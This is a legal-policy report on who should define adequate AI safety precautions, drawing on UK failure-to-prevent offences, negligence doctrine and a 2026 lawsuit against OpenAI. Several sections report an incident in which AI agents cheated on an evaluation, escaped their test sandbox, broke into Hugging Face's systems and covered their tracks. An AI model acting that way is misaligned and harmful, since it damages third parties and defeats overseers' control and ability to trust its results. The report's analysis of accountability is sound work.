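# Who should decide what counts as adequate AI safety procedures: courts, regulators, standards bodies or developers

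## Failure-to-prevent offences and the undefined duty to take adequate precautions

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when a specified wrong or harm occurs and it cannot prove that it had adequate or reasonable precautions in place. The United Kingdom introduced the model for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to the facilitation of tax evasion and to fraud. In August 2026 a legal researcher proposed applying it to harm done by AI systems. The verdict in such a case would depend on whether the company's safety precautions were good enough, and therefore largely on who sets that standard.

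### How the British offences work

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, set out the older general rule in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). A company was usually liable only for crimes committed by someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will". Parliament has since widened that rule. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits within the scope of their authority. Prosecutors must still show that a senior person committed the offence. The barrister Jonathan Fisher (2025), in *Failure to prevent*, describes the failure-to-prevent offences as a fundamental shift away from that approach, because they put the onus on the company to show what it did beforehand.

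Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 is the template for failure-to-prevent offences. Suppose a sales agent pays an official to win a contract for a company. The prosecutor must prove that the agent committed bribery, even if the agent was never prosecuted for it. The prosecutor must also prove that the agent was "associated" with the company, meaning that the agent performed services for it or on its behalf, and that the agent intended to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. The prosecutor need not prove what the directors knew. The company is then guilty of its own offence unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to stop associated persons from bribing. Rory O'Sullivan points out in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* (2025) that the offence does not attribute the agent's bribery to the company. Australia and Malaysia have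 since adopted versions of the model.

Under the Criminal Finances Act 2017, a company is guilty of an offence if it fails to prevent someone acting for it, such as a banker, from knowingly helping a taxpayer evade tax. Separate offences cover UK and foreign taxes, and neither requires that the helper meant to benefit the company. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 restores that requirement for fraud: the employee, agent or other associated person must have intended to benefit the organisation or those it serves. It applies only to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025, and the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024) confirms that prosecutors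 need not show that managers ordered the fraud or knew of it.

In the tax and fraud offences, Parliament replaced "adequate" with "reasonable". The company must prove that, when the offence took place, it had "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was not reasonable to expect any. Later improvements do not count towards the defence.

All three Acts use the word "prove", which the Law Commission says normally places a legal burden on the defendant. The company must then persuade the court that its claim is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities). With a lighter "evidential" burden, it would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it to the criminal standard. Under the Acts as they stand, a jury that finds the evidence about a company's procedures evenly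 balanced must convict. Doubt about what the company did therefore counts against it, and in practice so does much of the doubt about what it should have done.

### What Parliament left open

None of the three Acts defines adequate or reasonable procedures. The 2017 and 2023 Acts define "prevention procedures" only by their purpose, as procedures designed to prevent associated persons from committing the offence. They do not specify how well designed the procedures must be, how much money the company must spend on them or how often they may fail. Parliament required ministers to publish guidance on procedures that companies can adopt, but did not make that guidance binding. The 2017 Act also allows the Chancellor of the Exchequer to approve guidance prepared by someone else.

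Judges have not settled the vocabulary either. O'Sullivan found that the bribery judgments and the official guidance use "adequate" interchangeably with "effective" and "appropriate", though the three words set different tests. A company needs the defence only when somebody has already paid a bribe, so no defendant could ever succeed if "effective" meant that the procedures had worked. It has to mean something like "effective in general, though not this time", which requires a judgement about how much failure is tolerable.

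The lack of a definition has been less of a problem for bribery, because most of the precautions are familiar. O'Sullivan describes many of those in the official guidance as common sense, and the judge who approved a settlement with Rolls-Royce listed similar ones: risk assessment, due diligence on intermediaries, staff training and independent compliance officers. There are far fewer settled practices for controlling autonomous AI agents, and most of them are found inside the companies that a prosecutor would be charging.

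### Slabe's proposal for harm done by AI

An incident in July 2026 prompted the proposal to extend the model. During an internal OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards, AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. According to Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the agents broke in as part of an effort to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated and found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed,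 and Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but partnered with it to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry.

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia's public sector, argues that the conduct was criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach. A human who did the same would have committed a series of offences, but an AI system is not a legal person, an employee or a senior manager, and it has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to the company. The existing British failure-to-prevent offences have the same problem, because each requires a crime by an associated *person*.

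Slabe would therefore base the offence on harm rather than on an underlying crime. The prosecution would have to prove that the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. Otherwise the offence would not cover the July incident, because the agents were under internal evaluation. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

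Read literally, the draft's phrase "developed and deployed" excludes a business that deploys another developer's model. Slabe also describes the defence in one place as reasonable precautions with due diligence and in another as "all reasonable care", which sounds like a stricter test. Under either wording, the benchmark against which a court measures the company's precautions is as undefined as in the British Acts.

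Slabe rejects two simpler designs that would avoid the problem. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system much like an employee, so that its conduct counts as that of the firm that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the firm's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. A court would also have to find a state of mind, and Diamantis's method of inferring one from patterns of harmful conduct could require a long and costly investigation. Under an offence that starts from harm, the prosecutor would not have to fit an AI system's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for people.

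The other design is strict liability, under which the developer is liable for the harm however careful it was. Gabriel Weil has argued for this in civil law, comparing developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. Slabe has some sympathy with the idea where the aim is compensation, but thinks it wrong for a serious crime. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory and public welfare offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. It would also deter useful work, since AI, unlike transporting nuclear waste, has many kinds of benefits.

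These are good reasons for having a defence, but it requires a court to decide what precautions are adequate. Nobody needs to decide this under attribution or strict liability, whereas in Slabe's version it is the central issue of the trial. The assurance that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about" holds only if the laboratory can find out beforehand what a court will accept.

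### Whether any country has enacted such an offence

No jurisdiction is known to have done so as of early December 2026. Italy has come closest. Legislative Decree 160/2026 amends the Italian penal code with effect from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Maurizio Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, reports that it creates criminal liability for those who develop, modify or use high-risk AI systems without adequate safety guarantees, with sentences of up to ten years. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* adds that omitting safety measures is now among the crimes for which companies themselves are liable under the country's "231" regime. A company can defend itself under that regime by showing that it had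 adopted and effectively applied a suitable compliance programme, so the regime closely resembles the British offences. Guilt depends on whether the safety measures were good enough under both the Italian law and Slabe's proposal, but the Italian crime lies in somebody's omission of those measures, whereas under Slabe's proposal the case starts from the harm and the company must then account for its precautions.

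A related British proposal got partway through Parliament before failing. On 18 March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, moved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to the text in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), they would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or threatening national security, to supply one without assessing it for that risk, or to identify the risk and take no steps to mitigate it before release. The maximum sentence was five years. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that, for users under 18, the amendments also covered content on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, among other things. The proposed offences differed from strict failure-to-prevent offences because they required no resulting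 harm and offered no general defence of adequate precautions. But they too left the required precautions undefined, since the clause on terrorism and national security did not specify what a risk assessment must cover or how much mitigation is enough.

The Lords backed the national-security amendment by 203 votes to 148 (Danielle de Wolfe, LBC). The Commons rejected the chatbot proposals on 14 April (Patricia Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026), and two days later the Lords declined to insist on them by 121 votes to 115 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). In that last debate, the minister, Lord Hanson, said the disagreement was over which method would be most effective and enforceable, and he preferred regulation under the Online Safety Act 2023 (Parallel Parliament). Kidron replied that the promised regulations offered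 neither enforcement nor redress.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations. Those regulations may allow Ofcom, the communications regulator, to cover AI services in its codes of practice. Ministers must report on progress by 31 December unless they have laid draft regulations by then. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes this as groundwork only, though the Act also creates offences, which apply to companies, of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images.

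The failure-to-prevent model is still spreading. Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* reports that the Fisher Review has recommended an offence for online platforms that fail to prevent fraud by their users. Natalie Turney's *Failure to prevent online harms?* (2026) proposes criminal and civil versions for online harms generally. In 2022, the Law Commission had already included computer misuse among its options for new failure-to-prevent offences.

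### Who writes the benchmark, and what weight it carries

Seven candidates could credibly set the benchmark. Courts can define it case by case after harm occurs. Ministers can publish guidance, as they do for bribery, tax and fraud. Prosecutors can influence it through deferred prosecution agreements, settlements that suspend a criminal charge while the company meets conditions, often including changes to its compliance programme. A regulator can issue a code, perhaps with help from an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Standards bodies can write technical standards by consensus. Developers already publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most capable models and what safeguards they will apply. Under co-regulation, industry or outside experts draft a code that a public authority then approves, registers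 or rejects.

Choosing the author settles only half of the matter. Parliament would also have to decide what a court does with the text, and there are four possibilities:

- The benchmark is irrelevant. The court ignores it and judges the precautions from scratch.
- It is one factor among several. The court considers whether the company followed the text, and may still find a compliant company's precautions inadequate or a non-compliant company's adequate.
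- It creates a rebuttable presumption. A company that followed the text counts as having adequate precautions unless the prosecution proves otherwise, which hands much of the burden of proof back to the prosecution.
- It is a conclusive safe harbour. Compliance is a complete defence, and the parties can argue only about whether the company complied.

A developer's own safety policy is useful evidence if it is one factor among several, but treating it as a safe harbour would let the defendant set the standard by which it is judged. O'Sullivan recounts that Airbus held an anti-corruption certificate for the design of its compliance programme while its staff deliberately circumvented the procedures, and the judge who approved the company's settlement in 2020 concluded that the procedures were not adequate. Had the law treated the certificate as conclusive, Airbus would have had a complete defence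 on the same facts.

Suppose an offence on Slabe's model had been in force in July 2026 and a prosecutor had charged OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The company might dispute that the harm reached the threshold, since Slabe describes the damage as contained, or argue that testing a system does not count as using it. If it lost on both points, it would have to prove that its precautions were adequate when the agents got out, including its decision to run them with reduced safeguards, the isolation of the test environment, and staff monitoring of the agents. Each side would bring expert witnesses and documents. The verdict could depend on which of those documents the judge tells the jury to measure the company against, and on whether the jury is free to disagree with that document.

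## The case for courts deciding after the event

If Parliament gives no document special weight, the jury can disagree with all of them and decide for itself whether what the company did was reasonable. The main argument for this approach is that a court sees what went wrong and what the company knew about the danger beforehand, while anyone who writes rules in advance has to guess. Isolating the test environment would be on any sensible checklist for testing AI agents, and OpenAI could have marked that item as done in July 2026. A court could also ask whether the isolation was good enough for agents that the company was running with reduced safeguards.

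Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that a regulator has to update its requirements before harm occurs, whereas a court hearing a civil claim can judge each case on its merits afterwards.

### Why an industry's habits are no excuse

Courts have long refused to let an industry's usual behaviour define what counts as careful. The best-known authority is an American shipping case decided by a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost its last barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. Both tugs' masters owned radio sets, but the sets did not work, and the tug owner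 had neither supplied nor checked them.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owner's best argument was that most of the trade did without radios. Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected it. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required."

That statement went further than the case needed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to AI and describes sailing without a working receiver as common practice at the time. But Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", since one line equipped its tugs and the others left it to their crews, so he only had to choose between careful and slack operators. Later courts have followed the broader principle anyway. Go Syfert's citation record, *The Tj Hooper*, includes a 2023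 ruling that quotes a federal appeals court's view that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk

If custom does not decide the matter, a court needs another test. Hand supplied one fifteen years later in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss if it happens (L).

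Suppose a developer is about to test a hacking agent that has a 1 in 200 chance of escaping and doing £20 million of damage to other companies' systems. P times L is then £100,000. The developer would be careless not to buy stronger isolation that removed the risk for £60,000, but the formula would not require it if it cost £250,000. If the chance of escape is really 1 in 50, P times L rises to £400,000 and the formula does require the £250,000 precaution. Nearly all of the dispute in an AI case would be about P, which expert witnesses would have to estimate. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left open whether custom might set the standard at night.

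English law has a stricter version. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued successfully after an underground roadway collapsed on her husband. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make such roadways secure. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of safety case law, the Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach, so the burden of proof falls on the defendant, as it does in the failure-to-prevent offences. The same source quotes Lord Justice Asquith as saying that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and succeeds only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them.

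In the example above, a developer who declined to spend £250,000 against a risk worth £100,000 would escape liability under Hand's formula but probably not under *Edwards*. Asquith named no ratio, but a cost two and a half times the risk is hardly grossly disproportionate. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, still cites the *Edwards* test to explain what the criminal law on workplace safety requires, although the case was a civil claim and predates the 1974 Act containing that law.

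### How scholars would apply negligence to AI developers

The closest legal writing on AI developers concerns negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm through lack of reasonable care. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case that now looks prescient, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes through a weakness in the containment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable.

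Kierans and colleagues report that American courts usually treat a breach of industry standards, customs or best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulation is typically necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. They infer that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, already have potential legal force. A written standard is then one of several factors a court weighs.

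Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that meeting industry standards is no defence if the entire industry lags behind. A reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques, though not the cutting-edge research. But Choi doubts that a reasonableness standard works well where experts disagree deeply. Long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed, and NIST acknowledges in its framework that there is a lack of consensus on how to measure the risks. Choi suggests that AI may be better suited to the "customary care" standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of practice is not negligent, even if the majority strongly objects.

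This would largely reverse *The T.J. Hooper* for AI. Choi argues that it would still differ from self-regulation, because developers would have to testify about their customs and courts could punish obviously unacceptable practices. But medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners, while only a handful of competing companies develop the most advanced AI. If they all ran hazardous tests behind similar barriers, a customary-care standard would tend to excuse them all.

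Ketan Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the 2024 article, gives the fullest defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a general duty of care suits models that can do almost anything, and that it covers harm from a company's internal use of a model, which the law on defective products would not. This duty also lets a court consider the wider benefits of a model.

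Ramakrishnan thinks carelessness is hard to prove, since the injured person has to find evidence of what happened inside the developer. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which the jury may find the developer negligent without further evidence if a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care, which is very close to the burden in Slabe's proposed offence.

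Even so, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse. A developer that investigates a new danger creates evidence for people who may later sue it, so liability discourages research that everyone else depends on. Reversing the burden of proof would partly counter this, because a company that kept no records would struggle to prove its defence. But companies would still be tempted to avoid investigating questions whose answers might look bad in court.

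### R v Skansen Interiors

The first contested trial under section 7 of the Bribery Act shows that other companies may learn little from a verdict. The defendant, Skansen, was an office refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff in one open-plan room. In 2013 it won two London contracts worth £6 million in total. Its managing director had agreed to pay a project manager at the property firm that ran the tender, and the company made two payments totalling £10,000 against invoices for surveys and drawings that nobody had produced. A third payment, of £29,000, was due when the work finished.

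Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, whose firm defended Skansen, describe the case in *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*. A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious and opened an investigation. He found no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. The managing director agreed to follow it but tried to make the third payment a few days later. Skansen stopped the payment, dismissed him and reported the matter to the police. Prosecutors still charged the company. They thought they could not offer a settlement because the company was dormant by then, and they told the court that a conviction would "send a message" to the industry.

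Skansen argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate procedures to tell staff not to pay bribes. It relied on these controls:

- general policies on honest and ethical dealing, one of them on laminated card on the office walls
- several levels of approval for invoices
- clauses in the two contracts that prohibited bribery
- the fact that it had caught the largest payment before the money left

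The prosecution answered that Skansen had few records of its compliance efforts, no training and no evidence that staff had read the policies. Nobody had been responsible for preventing bribery, and the company had not reacted when the Bribery Act came in. According to Clifford Chance's *First Contested Prosecution for Failure to Prevent Bribery* (2018), prosecutors also argued that the new policy was an admission that the old arrangements were deficient. The jury convicted Skansen, but because the company had no assets, the judge could impose only an absolute discharge, a conviction without punishment.

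English juries do not give reasons, and the judge did not say what procedures would have been adequate. Qureshi and colleagues infer that even small companies may need documented procedures aimed specifically at bribery. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that a senior official at the Serious Fraud Office cited the case as a reminder of the "high bar" for the defence. Both readings are plausible, but neither comes from the jury. What the next company needs to do depends on the jurors' reasons. They may have objected to the lack of training, or more to the fact that senior managers could have suspicious invoices moved to an unrelated account. Or they may have credited the new chief executive, and not any procedure, with stopping the third payment.

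The rules in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Edwards* exist because judges wrote down their reasoning. A jury trial of an AI developer would produce nothing comparable unless an appeal court later ruled on the judge's directions to the jury. If the jury acquitted, competitors could not tell whether it had approved of the isolation, the monitoring or the decision to run the test at all.

### Whether companies get fair warning

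The main objection to courts deciding after the event is that a company learns what the law required of it only after it has acted, and in a criminal case it learns by being convicted. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The European Court of Human Rights has taken this to mean that people must be able to foresee what the criminal law prohibits, though not with certainty. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), which concerned a supermarket manager convicted of selling products reserved for pharmacies, the court accepted that people may need legal advice to work out what a law means. It added that it expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work.

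English judges have been similarly tolerant. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of gross negligence manslaughter argued that the offence was too uncertain to satisfy Article 7. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the elements of the offence were clear and that whether the negligence was gross was a question of fact for the jury.

The US Supreme Court has both upheld and struck down criminal laws that rest on broad standards. In *Nash v. United States* (1913) it upheld criminal liability for undue restraints of trade, observing that the law often makes a person's fate depend on correctly estimating how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) it struck down a criminal ban on "unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessities as too vague. An offence of failing to take the precautions a known danger called for looks closer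 to *Nash*, particularly as developers themselves publish warnings about the dangers.

British workplace safety law is the nearest precedent. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it a crime for employers not to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* describes one prosecution, *R v HTM* (2006), in which two road workers had died when the lighting tower they were moving touched overhead power cables. The Court of Appeal ruled that the employer could give the jury evidence of how foreseeable such an accident had been.

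So fair-warning doctrine would probably not defeat a failure-to-prevent offence for AI. But a law can easily satisfy that doctrine and still be hard to comply with. An employer that moves lighting towers can consult decades of practice, but a lawyer advising a developer on a new kind of agent can only explain the legal test, with little basis for predicting what a jury will think it requires.

### California's suit against OpenAI

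A civil case may bring the question of what counts as adequate safety procedures before a court sooner than any criminal statute does. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that the company tested its technology without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

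The suit does not allege negligence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim of public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the community shares. Bonta wants orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. (Florida did plead negligence, in two of the ten counts of a suit that it filed in June, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.)

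OpenAI's first public response resembled the tug owner's defence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesman said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If the court follows *The T.J. Hooper*, a shared challenge will not excuse weak precautions, though it may be good evidence that stronger ones were hard to devise. OpenAI also points to the changes it has made since, which Xinhua reports as more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring. In an English criminal trial, a prosecutor could use those improvements as the prosecution used Skansen's new policy.

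The case could end without any finding on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The parties may settle, or the court may decide only that OpenAI misled the public, which would not require it to say what safeguards the company should have had. The nuisance claim comes closer to raising that question, because the court would have to consider whether OpenAI had interfered unreasonably with public rights. If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide it, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Other developers could then read the judge's reasons, although a trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts.

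## The case for non-binding government guidance

Ministers can tell companies in advance what kind of precautions they have in mind and still leave the verdict to a jury. Parliament chose this arrangement for all three British failure-to-prevent offences. Section 9 of the Bribery Act requires ministers to publish guidance on preventing bribery, and section 204 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 requires the same for fraud. Under section 204, the minister needs to consult only the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice, and may revise the guidance at any time. Parliament does not have to approve it.

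An AI offence would need only a similar clause. A minister would publish principles with some examples, each developer would work out how the principles applied to its own systems, and a court could disagree with either the minister or the developer.

### The six principles

The guidance on bribery, the Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010*, came out in March 2011 and rests on six principles. One of its case studies concerns a manufacturer that wants to sell specialist equipment to a foreign government, in a country where local convention requires foreign firms to work through a local agent. The case study deals with the checks on the agent, and the ministry's commentary on the principles supplies the rest:

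- Proportionate procedures: the company fits its precautions to its risks. An agent who negotiates with officials needs much closer control than a supplier of IT services.
- Top-level commitment: the board makes clear that it will not tolerate bribery, and takes part in critical decisions such as whether to enter this market.
- Risk assessment: the company periodically assesses its exposure and writes down the result. Here it should notice two of the ministry's warning signs, a public contract and an intermediary who deals with officials.
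- Due diligence: the company asks candidates about their ownership, experience and other business ties, follows up references and checks the answers with the local authorities. It also asks whether it really needs an agent and whether the fee is reasonable.
- Communication and training: the company trains the staff who are bidding for the contract, and perhaps the agent too, and gives people a confidential way to report suspicions.
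- Monitoring and review: the company repeats its checks on the agent, and looks at its procedures again after a change of government or a bribery incident.

The ministry wrote eleven case studies of this kind but put them in an appendix outside the statutory guidance. It warned readers not to treat them as setting a standard or as conclusive proof that procedures are adequate or inadequate. The Home Office later used the same six headings for fraud.

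### What weight the guidance carries in court

The Home Office is explicit about the status of the fraud guidance that it published in November 2024 under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*:

- The legislation is binding, but the guidance is advisory.
- A court will take a company's adherence to the principles into account.
- A company that departs from the suggested procedures does not automatically lose its defence, because a court may consider different procedures reasonable.
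- The guidance is not a safe harbour. Even strict compliance "will not necessarily amount to having reasonable procedures" where a company faces particular risks, arising from the unique facts of its business, that it has not addressed.
- Only the courts can determine whether a company had reasonable procedures in a particular case.

The guidance is therefore one factor among several. The Ministry of Justice took much the same position in 2011. It was less explicit about safe harbours, but it warned that certified compliance with an independent anti-bribery standard might not be enough.

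The condition in the fourth point would matter a great deal for AI. A company with ordinary fraud risks can reasonably infer that following the guidance closely will probably keep it safe. But a developer testing a new kind of agent nearly always faces risks peculiar to its own business, so the exception would cover most of the cases a prosecutor was likely to bring.

The Home Office comes closest to setting a firm rule when it discusses risk assessment. It accepts that a company may sometimes reasonably take no measures against a particular risk, but says it will "rarely" be reasonable not to have assessed the risks at all. A company that decides against a precaution should record the decision and who authorised it. A court may find that an old risk assessment was no longer fit for purpose. Industries may write more detailed guidance for their members, but that is also advisory, and the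 Home Office's guidance takes priority if the two conflict.

### How ministers wrote the bribery guidance

The government added section 9 to its draft Bill after debate on the new offence. The Ministry of Justice (2010) then consulted for eight weeks on draft guidance. According to the UK government's *Bribery Act 2010 post legislative scrutiny memorandum*, 80% of the 179 responses came from business, but Transparency International and other anti-corruption groups also sent substantial ones. Officials discussed the draft at seven events around the country and in meetings with trade bodies, law firms and campaigners.

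The Act was due to come into force in April 2011, but the government had agreed to give companies at least three months with the final guidance. It published the guidance on 30 March and brought the Act into force on 1 July. Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, wrote in the foreword that he had listened carefully to business, and that combating bribery was "largely about common sense, not burdensome procedures".

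Ministers could accept the same trade-off for AI. Developers would know the government's view before they could be prosecuted, but the offence could not take effect until officials had finished writing the guidance. The fraud offence took longer to come into force, nearly two years after the Act passed in October 2023.

### Whether companies use it

The best figures come from a survey, commissioned by two government departments, of 500 small and medium-sized firms that exported goods or planned to. The UK government's memorandum summarises the results. Two-thirds of the firms had heard of the Act or of the corporate offence. Of the firms that knew of the Act, nearly three-quarters had not heard of the guidance, yet almost three-quarters thought they knew enough to put adequate procedures in place. About nine in ten of those that had consulted the guidance found it useful.

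Around four in ten firms had introduced measures to prevent bribery. They had spent an average of £2,730, with a median of £1,000. Firms that took professional advice paid an average of £3,740 for it. The memorandum also reports that compliance consultants "fully exploited" the demand the Act created, and that industry groups wrote more specific guidance, including guidance for infrastructure companies.

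Lack of awareness would be a smaller problem in AI, because the companies developing the most advanced models have large legal departments that would read anything a minister published. The survey is more useful as evidence of who supplies the detail, since many firms paid somebody else to turn the principles into procedures. It did not measure whether those procedures prevented bribery. The government's belief that the offence has been "broadly successful" in getting companies to assess their risks is based largely on feedback, anecdotes and private research.

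Cowton and Smith (2025), in *The UK Bribery Act 2010 Offence of Failure to Prevent Bribery*, assessed the guidance as practical advice for companies and compared it with its equivalents abroad, especially in the United States. They concluded that the guidance is useful, but companies can improve significantly on it by drawing on other sources.

Other governments have copied it all the same. Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, in force since September 2024, has an adequate-procedures defence, and the law requires a minister to publish guidance. The Attorney-General's Department published it in August 2024. Its headings largely match the British ones, including the role of top-level management, risk assessment, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Like the British guidance, it leaves the final decision on adequacy to the courts. The Government of Bermuda's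 *The Bribery Act 2016* has almost the same subtitle as the British text, and Argentina used the British guidance as a model for its own. The approach is easy to copy, but its popularity is only weak evidence that it prevents bribery.

### The House of Lords review

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Bribery Act in 2018 and 2019. The committee held 23 evidence sessions, received 61 written submissions and concluded that the Act was exemplary, as UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 "an exemplary piece of legislation", say Lords Committee* (2019) reports. It was less satisfied with the guidance. It accepted that the passages on corporate hospitality were as clear as anyone could expect before judges had interpreted the law, but it asked for clearer examples. It also wanted the ministry to:

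- suggest procedures that would be "likely to provide a good defence" if a small or medium-sized firm adopted them
- make clear that every business needs a risk assessment, and that all but the smallest are likely to need procedures tailored to them and staff trained to follow those procedures
- withdraw the shorter "quick start" guide once it had made these changes.

The government rejected all three recommendations in the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019). It said that it was not best placed to give more examples or suggest procedures likely to provide a good defence, and that it would not be right for government or prosecutors to do so. It said companies should consult lawyers and compliance professionals, and small firms could ask their trade bodies. Five years later, however, the Home Office went some way towards the second recommendation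 by warning in its fraud guidance about companies that have no risk assessment.

The committee also considered whether "adequate" procedures had to be stricter than "reasonable" ones. The worry was that a jury might infer from the bribe alone that the procedures were inadequate. The House of Lords report calls this very unlikely, because any judge would surely tell the jury to take the circumstances into account. The committee therefore did not recommend amending the Act, but asked the ministry to state in the guidance that "adequate" means nothing more stringent than "reasonable in all the circumstances". It preferred the latter wording for any future offence.

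The Ministry of Justice agreed that the distinction made no practical difference, but did not commit to changing the guidance. It said that the meaning was for the courts to decide and that nobody had reported a problem. The update log on the official page, *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*, lists no revision of the guidance since then.

Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021) records a debate on the report in which Baroness Bowles, a Liberal Democrat, recalled that during the passage of the Bribery Act "reasonable in all circumstances" had seemed too high a standard and "adequate" a lower one, but that others had since argued the reverse. She took some comfort from a senior judge's remark that he would have treated the two as equivalent, but she still wanted clarification.

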